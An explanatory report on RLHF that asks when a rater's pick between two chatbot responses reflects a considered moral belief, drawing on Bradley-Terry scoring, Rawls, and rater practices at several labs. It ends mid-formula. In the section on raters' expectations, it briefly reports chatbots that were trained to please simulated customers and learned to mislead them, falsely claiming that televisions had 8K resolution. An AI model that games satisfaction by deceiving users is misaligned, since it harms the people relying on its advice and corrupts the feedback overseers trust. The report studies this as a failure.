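# Whether choosing the better AI response expresses a moral belief

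## Choosing between two AI responses and holding a moral belief

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and use them to make a chatbot produce more responses like the ones people chose. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers commonly describe its purpose as aligning AI with human preferences and values, often without saying how preferences differ from values.

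Preferring one piece of text to another differs from believing that an act is right or wrong, and a person can do either without the other. The question is therefore when a choice between two responses reveals what the chooser believes, on reflection, to be right. Research papers call the people who choose annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. In this report, "rater" covers all of them, paid or volunteer, and a "response comparison" is the task of picking the better of two responses to one request.

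### From a choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method in its title into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow users' requests. Raters then compare responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response. Finally, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training software shifts the first model towards responses that score well. The reward model takes the raters' place in this last step, scoring responses that no person has read.

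Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some developers let raters grade their choice on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers have typically kept only which response won, not the grade, when training the reward model.

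Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It also serves to infer the strength of competitors from their wins and losses. If response A has the score a and response B the score b, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its scores fit the choices that raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so a model that scored the rejected response well above the chosen one pays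 heavily.

Anyone who uses this formula to interpret choices assumes that all the merits of a response combine into a single underlying strength, which raters perceive with some random error. A rater's choice of the lower-scoring response counts as chance variation, even if she disagreed with the other raters on principle. The formula also doesn't specify what strength consists of. In a sport it is the ability to win matches, while in a response it is whatever moved raters to choose it.

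Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute the assumption that people choose by a single score and depart from their best choice only through random error. Some departures are systematic, as when rewording the same facts changes people's answers. Some values may also not be measurable on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They do not accept it for sharp moral dilemmas, where one would most like to know what a rater believes.

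Not every developer follows the three steps. Some train the chatbot directly on the choices, without a reward model. Others have a language model compare the responses, sometimes by applying written principles. Lambert describes the exact balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models as unknown. Training directly on the choices doesn't settle what a human choice means. Having a language model make the comparison shifts the question to the people who wrote the principles and to the texts the model learned from.

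### The false sick note

Suppose a user who feels well wants Friday off and asks a chatbot for help writing a sick note to an employer. Response A curtly declines and suggests asking for leave honestly. Response B is warm and writes the false note, ready to send, and a rater picks B.

She may choose B because she likes its friendly tone, whereas A reads like a reprimand. She may find B more useful, since the user asked for a note and B contains one. Or she may believe that B does the right thing, perhaps because she thinks that workers are entitled to a rest and that this lie harms nobody. Her choice expresses a moral belief only in the last case. In the other two, she could still believe that nobody should write such a note.

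A choice of response A would be no easier to interpret. One rater might choose it because they think lying to an employer is wrong, and another because the note in B sounds fake and would get the user caught. In every case, the comparison records approval, meaning a favourable verdict on a response, whatever the reason.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, find the same gap in the method as a whole. A comparison does not show why a rater preferred one answer or how strongly, and it gives her no way to separate her personal taste from her view of the public good. The training data therefore does not distinguish deep moral commitments from surface preferences. If three raters pick B for different reasons, their records are identical, and each raises B's score in the same way.

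People draw moral distinctions that a choice between two responses cannot express. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 respondents across 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Respondents often separated what the AI should do by default from what it should do if a user requests it. A person might well want a chatbot to steer users towards honesty but still write a fake sick note for someone who insists. If she has to choose between a response that encourages honesty and one that writes the note, her choice can express only half of that view. The survey answers averaged only about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and are no better a guide to reflective belief than the comparisons are.

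Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that raters normally judge usefulness or something close to it. They say a typical verdict concerns "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows the instructions or how well a robot achieves its goal. A person can call something a good lockpick without approving of burglary, and a rater can likewise call response B a good answer to the request without thinking it good that anyone gave it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such verdicts as data about the standards that suit an assistant's role, and object only to describing them as the rater's own preferences.

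The rater may not be giving her own view. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater's verdict can play. She may be extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case she should pick what the company would pick. She may be supplying evidence, either about some fact or about what her community thinks. Or she may be exercising authority as one of a representative group of citizens who decide how the system should behave. A rater in the first role could choose A because a company would not want its product to write lies, while privately seeing nothing wrong with the note. Which role she takes depends largely on her instructions, and Coyne argues that vague instructions produce a mixture of verdicts given in different roles, which nobody can separate afterwards.

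### Considered moral belief

The term "moral belief" also needs care, because people voice moral opinions that they would take back after a minute's thought. The American philosopher John Rawls spent much of his career asking which moral judgements should count in the search for principles of justice. His paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) starts by describing a competent moral judge. She is of at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, allows for her own prejudices, and can imagine each of the competing interests as if it were hers. Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral opinions out of this description. He wanted to test principles against the verdicts of competent judges, and the test would be circular if judges had to accept those principles to count as competent.

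Even a competent judge does not always produce a considered judgement. Rawls set seven requirements:

- The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequence of the verdict, such as punishment.
- She does not stand to gain from it personally.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests and is not hypothetical; preferably it is of an ordinary kind that people have had occasion to think about.
- She has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
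- She feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same one on similar cases at other times and places.
- She reaches it without consciously applying a system of ethical principles, though she may reflect at length.

The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) gives a shorter and looser account. Considered judgements are now those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". Rawls trusts a judgement when the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He discounts it when she hesitates or has little confidence in it, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain one way or the other.

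Rawls does not treat the judgements that survive as final either. A person can compare them with general principles and revise whichever side seems weaker. Rawls calls the state she reaches after weighing the alternatives "reflective equilibrium". Someone who sees no harm in the sick note might change her mind when she notices that the same principle would excuse a colleague who invents an illness and leaves her with a double shift.

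For judging response comparisons, a considered moral belief is what a person holds to be right or wrong after adequate information, time and reflection, with no personal stake distorting the judgement. This definition adapts Rawls's but omits some of his conditions. It doesn't require agreement among competent judges, because agreement bears on whether a verdict is correct, and a person can hold a considered belief that others reject. It also drops the rule against applying principles, which kept Rawls's test from being circular, because a rater who rejects B on a principle against lying plainly has a moral belief. Finally, it allows hypothetical cases, since banning them would exclude the sick note and every other comparison based on an invented request.

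The word "distorting" is there because of an objection by the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, which Edward (2022) reports and tries to answer in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*. A person of colour has a strong personal stake in the claim that nobody should receive less consideration for being a person of colour. Under Rawls's rule, she should apparently set that judgement aside, but she has excellent grounds for it and would be wrong to ignore it. Edward replies that she could start from cases in which she has less at stake, such as a university that fires someone over a tattoo, because any principle that covers those cases will also cover hers. This may answer the objection to Rawls's procedure for finding principles, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what she believes, since she obviously believes the claim and may have thought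 about it harder than most people. A stake disqualifies a judgement only when it distorts that judgement, as it might for a rater who sent her own employer a false sick note last month.

### Two wrong responses, or no moral question

If we replace response A with a response C, which writes the same lie as B and adds a forged doctor's certificate, a rater who has thought the matter through and considers both responses wrong can still pick B without hesitation. Her choice expresses the moral belief that a lie with a forgery is worse than the lie alone. It does not express the belief that writing the note is right, although B is recorded as the chosen response, just as it was against A. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

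In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number to both responses' scores leaves every probability unchanged, so no particular score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

Voters sometimes reject both answers when they are allowed to. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines human votes between the answers of two models, where voters could also choose a tie or "both are bad". They chose "both are bad" 17.0 per cent of the time and a tie 18.7 per cent of the time, so more than a third of the votes named no winner. A "both are bad" vote may be a complaint about errors or style as easily as a moral objection. But an interface that offered only A or B would have recorded every one of these votes as a preference.

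Many comparisons raise no moral question. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two passable poems; a reader can prefer one without making a moral judgment. Greetings and routine factual answers give even less basis for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that raters must choose in these cases too, and that these choices carry no information about values.

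Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) give a rough idea in *Value Imprint* of how often these comparisons involve moral questions. They read 6,501 items from the comparison data that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 and gave each item one label from a list of human values. Information seeking accounted for 36.96 per cent of the items, wisdom or knowledge for 30.75 per cent, duty and accountability for 9.52 per cent, and justice together with human and animal rights for 3.12 per cent. These labels describe the content of the conversations, not the raters' motives. They probably understate how often a moral question was present, because the list counts knowledge itself as a value and a user who asks how to forge a doctor's certificate is also seeking information.

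## Conditions under which a choice would report a moral belief

A rater who chooses between the two answers to the sick-note request weighs several things at once. One can write the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula as a sum of weighted differences:

a − b = (w₁ × moral difference) + (w₂ × difference in helpfulness) + (w₃ × difference in tone) + (w₄ × difference in manner of refusal)

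Each difference is positive if A is better on that quality and negative if B is better. Each weight is how much the quality matters to the rater. Bundling means that one response mixes these qualities, so a single choice has to cover them all.

Suppose a rater thinks A morally better, because it doesn't help anyone to lie, and this adds 1.0 to the gap. She dislikes A's scolding tone, which subtracts 1.6. To keep the sum short, let helpfulness and manner of refusal make no difference to her. The gap is then 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and

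P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)) ≈ 0.35

She picks B about 65 per cent of the time, even though she believes A is the right answer. If someone rewrote A in B's friendly tone, the gap would be 1.0 and she would pick A about 73 per cent of the time, with no change in what she believes.

Adding more raters like her makes the problem worse. If 11 of them choose independently, a majority chooses B about 84 per cent of the time, and with 101 of them this rises to about 99.9 per cent. Large samples cancel out accidental errors such as misclicks, which go in both directions, but a shared dislike of A's tone pushes every rater towards B. As the number of choices grew, a reward model trained on them would converge more closely on a score for B that is 0.6 above A's.

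A developer could not infer the raters' moral beliefs from the 35 per cent, because raters who think B morally better by 0.6 and don't care about tone would produce the same figure.

Real ratings suggest that the other terms can be large. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100, comparing responses to the same request. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and in the language of refusals and disclaimers with a rating 2.14 points lower. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found instead that length, sentiment, politeness and refusal each had little influence on which of two responses people chose. The data may explain part of this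 disagreement, because a feature's effect is its weight multiplied by the difference between the responses, and most pairs in the second dataset were nearly equal in length.

### Seven conditions

A faithful measure of moral belief is a procedure whose result depends on the rater's considered moral belief and would change if that belief changed. The sick-note comparison does poorly on this test. If the rater came to think B morally better by 1.0, the gap would move from −0.6 to −2.6 and her chance of picking A would drop from 35 to 7 per cent, but B would be her likelier choice before and after. A choice would be a faithful measure if:

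- the responses differ morally, and the rater notices the difference;
- they match in other respects, or their other differences vary independently of the moral one, or the rater judges those differences separately;
- the question asks for the rater's own moral verdict;
- a tie option lets her say that the responses are equal or that neither is acceptable;
- she has a view on the matter, and it survives repetition and rewording;
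- she has enough time and information, and no personal stake distorts her judgement;
- her factual beliefs about the effects of the response are sound.

When two responses do not differ morally, the first term of the sum is zero and only the rest can decide the choice. The same is true when the rater overlooks a moral difference. Lang and Forré (2025) capture this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where a person's verdict is the sum of the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Their example is an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. Similarly, a rater who skims response B may take it for an ordinary request for leave and approve of it without noticing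 the lie.

The arithmetic of the example is why moral content must be separated from everything else, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show what happens when it isn't. They took a public set of responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated artificial choices from a score that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on versions of the data in which the two qualities were more or less correlated. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy hardly fell, from 69.3 per cent with no correlation to 67.6 per cent with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the two qualities tended to favour different responses, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent, when guessing would give 50. A test on pairs like the training data would therefore miss the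 problem. The worry is realistic, because the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

Rewriting response A in a friendly voice is easy, but editing cannot make it as helpful as B, because the lie is what makes B useful to this user. The rater would have to judge separately whether the response does what the user wants and whether it is right to give it.

The wording of the question matters because a rater can apply many standards and, as Coyne's three roles show, may not be speaking for herself. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare routes a vehicle took in a simple game. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the pattern the researchers wanted, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. The game had no moral content, so the result shows only that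 wording can affect choices. The paper also cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such a choice may well be moral, but it expresses a view about how machines should behave, which can differ from the rater's view of what a person should do.

Without a tie option, a rater who sees no moral difference would have to choose on tone alone. Given the tone difference of −1.6, she would pick B about 83 per cent of the time, and her moral indifference would look like a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

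The formula treats a rater's weights as existing before the question is asked, but raters sometimes construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They then choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90 per cent survival" than when it is described as having "10 per cent mortality", although the facts are identical. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore look for answers that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and that fit the person's related attitudes and actual conduct. They don't demand perfect consistency. Someone who picks A in three quarters of contexts may have a real but weak preference, provided that her answers vary with considerations she has reason to care about and not with the order of presentation. The question must also be clear, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will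 give consistent answers to a different question from the one intended.

The definition of a considered moral belief requires time, information and freedom from a distorting stake. The stake is easy to overlook. Developers often collect comparisons from users, who type a request, see two responses and pick one, so the person judging the sick note is the same person who wants Friday off. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identify a related statistical problem, which is that people who write their own requests differ in what they ask as well as in what they like. Doctors ask specialised questions and may prefer technical answers, so a preference for jargon in medical conversations may reflect who was asking more than what most people want. Assigning requests to raters at random removes this problem, and usually the personal stake as well.

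### What raters expect to happen

Two raters can agree on every moral principle and still choose differently because they expect different consequences. One picks the false sick note because she thinks nobody will have to cover the shift, while another, who cares just as much about colleagues, rejects it because he knows somebody will.

A chatbot can create the mistaken expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to give advice on purchases, using a language model that played the customer and judged the advice as soon as the conversation ended. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had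 turned out before judging the advice, satisfaction and real value rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured this method. A customer who approves of the false answer about televisions has not endorsed lying, because she thinks the answer is true.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, directly tested whether beliefs about an AI's abilities change people's choices. They chose self-driving cars because most people have intuitions about driving, and made videos of them in a simulator. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video.

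Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair the car followed the same path, once in a faster style that would be dangerous if executed imperfectly and once more cautiously. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention and quality checks, and removed a few more at random to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers for which the person reported extremely high confidence.

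The groups differed, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the videos had no effect (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash video leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the other video (p = 0.015). The effect was small by statistical convention (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the opposite. Neither video group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

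The groups were assigned at random, so they should have held similar moral views about risk to pedestrians, and a difference in their choices is hard to attribute to those views. They most likely had different expectations of the car. In written comments, the group that saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, which supports this explanation. But a crash video might also make people wary of speed in general, whatever they think of this car. The analysis excluded more than two fifths of the participants and every answer given with less than extreme confidence, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary raters, let alone to people comparing chatbot responses.

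Dandekar and colleagues also argue that a rater should ideally judge by what the system will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect driver could do. Preferring a short road along a cliff edge makes sense for a car that never errs, but it could train a clumsier car to drive off the cliff. In a simulation with four levels of clumsiness, raters with the correct belief about the level produced the best-performing system at three of the four.

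### Whether preferences lose the content of values

Even a choice that met all seven conditions would only rank one response above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a ranking leaves out most of what a value is. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one option is better, without the reason why. People arrive at preferences through "thick" concepts such as health, humour or beauty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. On their account, a person judges the options by each concept that applies, then weighs those judgements against one another as far as she can before deciding.

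Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a single score for sharp dilemmas because people sometimes cannot weigh the competing values against each other. They imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. A weighted sum also implies that a sufficiently charming tone can outweigh any wrong, so no finite weight on moral content describes a rater who thinks charm should never count in favour of a lie.

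The missing reasons matter most when a developer wants to predict judgements about new cases. Suppose one rater objects to the sick note because it is a lie, and another because it leaves colleagues short-staffed. Each objection adds 1.0 in favour of A. If the next user wants to invent an illness to get out of a dull party, the first rater will object, but the second may not.

Researchers rarely address the difficulty. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values and 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The 79 per cent figure is approximate because the readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values.

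A defender of response comparisons can reply that a choice is still evidence of one of its causes for anyone who knows the others. If a developer has established that A's tone counts against it by 1.6, and finds that raters choose A 35 per cent of the time, the observed gap is −0.6, and adding back 1.6 recovers the moral difference of 1.0. Lang and Forré apply the same reasoning to the robot hand. If we know that people thought the hand was grasping the ball, we can attribute their approval to grasping and reward that in future. They prove that feedback can reveal a person's values if the set of observations is rich enough and we know every feature she considers and what she believes about each, but they concede that nobody has such a list of features for a real person.

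The right features are hard to identify. Chen and colleagues counted cautionary phrases in each response as a stand-in for safety and found that they had almost no effect on ratings (0.05 points), even though raters had on average put the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100. The phrases were a poor stand-in because they had almost no relation to how safe people thought a response was. Across all seven qualities in the survey, people who gave a quality high priority favoured the chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not the responses that scored well on such textual measures.

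The reply shows that choices give some information about values, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already accept. They call the preferences that people express "information" about what we truly care about. Someone who knows the other causes of a rater's choice can infer which response she thinks is morally better, and roughly by how much. But to learn her reason, they would have to ask her or observe her choices across cases designed to tell the possible reasons apart.

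### One person's belief and a group's average

Correcting for tone also requires many choices. With a large group of raters, researchers can vary tone and moral content at random and estimate the average weight of each, a method called conjoint analysis in survey research. A single rater supplies far less data. Suppose she thinks A-type responses are better by 1.0 and makes six comparisons with everything else equal. The estimate of her preference would have a standard error of about 0.9, nearly as large as the preference itself. With 100 comparisons, the standard error would fall to about 0.2, but few people would make 100 careful judgements about false sick notes.

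Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. Individuals differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but the typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions of which response that person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

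A group's average, however precise, may not match the view of anyone in the group. Suppose responses A and B are equal in tone, half the raters think A is morally better by 3.0, and the other half think B is morally better by 1.0. The average favours A by 1.0, but no rater holds that view. The first half pick A about 95 per cent of the time and the second half about 27 per cent, so A is chosen 61 per cent of the time overall. A reward model that assumes one common score would estimate a gap of only 0.45 from these pooled choices, rather than the true average of 1.0.

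## What OpenAI and Anthropic asked their raters in 2022

A rater's choice can express her moral belief only if she is asked for her own moral judgment. Two papers from early 2022 describe what OpenAI and Anthropic asked their raters to do. OpenAI gave its raters detailed rules and hired people whose judgments tended to match those of its researchers. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what the key words meant.

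### OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors judged responses. For each request, a contractor read between four and nine responses and ranked them. Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs for training the reward model, minus any ties, which OpenAI discarded. Contractors also scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, but OpenAI did not ask them whether giving the response was morally right.

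OpenAI told contractors to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and does not damage property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI's examples of harmless behaviour included treating people with respect and not promoting illegal activity.

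These aims can conflict, and OpenAI ranked them differently at different stages. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when evaluating the finished models. During evaluation, they were still to favor a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

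Under the training rules, a contractor who compared the two answers to the sick-note request should have picked B, because B writes the note the user wants. Under the evaluation rules she might have picked A, although she could still have picked B under the exception if she considered one false sick note a slight harm. She could therefore follow both sets of rules and choose differently under each without changing her mind about lying to employers.

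OpenAI also selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75 per cent agreement as a rough cutoff. They also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive requests and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. After hiring, the researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the contractors, and do not claim to have captured human values in general. They note that the contractors' choices depended on the instructions, the paid setting and the employer.

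OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so the screening did not obviously make raters more consistent. Raters in either group could have agreed because they had similar moral views or tastes, or because they followed the same rules.

### Anthropic's two tasks

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages to a chatbot and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Raters could also indicate how strongly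 they preferred a response, and Anthropic left out the weakest preferences.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because they did not want to prescribe what the words mean. They picked their regular raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without testing whether the raters agreed with the researchers. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would work as well as a smaller, closely checked dataset. But about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data when Anthropic first chose which raters to keep. Most of the data came from a platform that paid by the task, which rewarded quick work.

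Raters were not entirely free, however, because Anthropic's longer instructions for the helpfulness task required the chatbot to be friendly, never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A rater judging the sick note could pick A as more helpful because of the rule against condoning bad behaviour, or B because it is friendly and does the job. Anthropic had separated helpfulness from harm, but its definition of helpfulness still contained a moral rule and a preference about tone.

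The red-teaming question comes closer to a moral one, but a response can be harmful or morally wrong without being both. A rater who thinks the false note is dishonest but hurts nobody can't express that when asked which response does more harm. In a message to its regular raters, Anthropic also suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful, so a rater might have picked a response because it was cruel or only because it was mistaken.

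The two tasks produced different verdicts. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other, so a model trained mainly on what raters found helpful tended to give higher scores to the responses they found harmful. The tasks used different conversations as well as different questions, so the wording alone may not explain this result. Still, it suggests that asking only which response was better would have hidden a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

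When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63 per cent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Suppose that every comparison has one favoured response, and that each person picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and 63 per cent agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.755. Each person would be picking the favoured response only about three times in four. OpenAI's 73 per cent measures agreement among raters, while Anthropic's 63 per cent measures agreement between raters and researchers, so the two figures do not show which company's raters were more consistent.

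### When the correct choice contradicts the rater's belief

Coyne classifies OpenAI's raters as extending the designers' judgement and Anthropic's as supplying evidence. Neither group exercised authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer that agrees to be bound by that sample's decisions.

A contractor might believe that writing the false sick note is wrong but know that OpenAI wants helpfulness first. She picks B, and she is right to, because her job is to extend the designers' judgement. She would still pick B if she later decided that such notes are harmless, so her choice cannot reliably show her moral belief, however carefully she works. If she had picked A because she thought the note was wrong, OpenAI would have had reason to treat her choice as an error.

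A rater's choices also don't necessarily show what the researchers believe. Ouyang and colleagues say they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because this was what they "really care about". But they put helpfulness first in training, because the alternative required difficult design decisions that they left for later.

A rater who supplies evidence may also have to set her own view aside. If the developer wants to know what her community thinks, and she sees nothing wrong with the note but knows that most of her neighbours would object, she should pick A. She should base her choice on her own moral belief only if the developer wants her independent judgement of what is right. Even a citizen exercising authority could think that nobody should send such a note but still vote to let chatbots write them for adults who ask, because she values personal freedom.

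The wording of a question can make the rater's role clear. Coyne's example, "Which best fits company policy?", asks raters to extend the designers' judgement. A question about whether most people would find a response offensive asks them for evidence about the community, and one about whether a system should be able to produce the response asks them for a decision. OpenAI's general instruction to ensure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless specifies none of these roles. Coyne suspects that confusion about roles partly explains why raters so often disagree.

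In an anonymous survey of OpenAI's contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. This is weak evidence against Coyne, because fewer than half of the team replied and OpenAI did not ask whose standard they were applying. They could each have been sure of their task while applying different standards. Coyne offers no direct evidence of mixed roles either, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach their work.

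How to interpret disagreement also depends on the raters' role. If Anthropic's raters were supposed to judge as its researchers would, the 63 per cent figure shows that they often failed. But if they were supposed to reveal what a varied group of people considers helpful or harmful, their disagreements with the researchers are part of the result. Anthropic's practice supports both readings, since it let raters interpret those words but also discussed hard cases with them in a group chat, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgement.

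### Asking separate questions

Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task by quality and choosing a suitable role for each. Some developers had already begun to split it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that they would not have to resolve the tension between the two.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the task more finely for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 short rules for Sparrow, including bans on making threats, using stereotypes, claiming to have feelings and offering financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. The trained Sparrow broke the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations.

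If one of the rules had been "do not help users deceive others", a rater could have reported that response B broke it, whatever she thought of B's tone. Her report would show that she understood the rule, though not that she agreed with it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a chatbot giving financial advice can still recognise when it does so. Glaese and colleagues also kept a second task in which raters picked the reply they thought best from several options. This choice mixed different considerations, as other preference choices do, and DeepMind trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement together.

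*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Peking University that also separates helpfulness from harm within each comparison. Its 28 full-time raters first checked each response against 19 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and animal abuse, and rated the severity of harmful ones on three levels. For each pair of responses to the same request, they then separately chose the more helpful one, the less harmful one and the better one overall.

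In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information, and both responses explain how. Raters marked both as severely harmful, then chose response A as more helpful and response B as less harmful. An ordinary comparison would have recorded only which response they preferred, not that they considered both unacceptable or that they judged the more helpful one to be more harmful.

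Ji and colleagues trained chatbots on the separate choices and on the overall choice. For one of the three base models, the version trained on separate choices was judged less harmful than the untrained model in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, against 88.6 per cent for the version trained on the overall choice. It also did better on helpfulness, at 87.4 against 84.3 per cent. The two versions also used different training methods, so the gain does not come from the separate questions alone.

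The harm question still mixes moral wrongs with legal and political ones, since its categories include copyright, national security and public order. For example, the guidelines class an unauthorised medium-scale protest as a moderate harm under public order. A rater who believes people have a right to protest without a permit would still have to label it as a harm. None of the 19 category names mentions lying, so she might have to mark the false sick note as safe even if she thinks it is wrong.

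Raters on this project also saw a suggested label and an analysis from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, before giving their own verdict. Ji and colleagues added this help because raters had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. They report that raters and researchers agreed 83.8 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement may be deference to GPT-4, because people who have read the same suggestion do not judge independently.

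### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether better instructions would settle most disagreements among people who know the subject. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. They scored eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, on 5-point scales with a written description of every point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing where their ratings differed.

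Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which in the form they used is

variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

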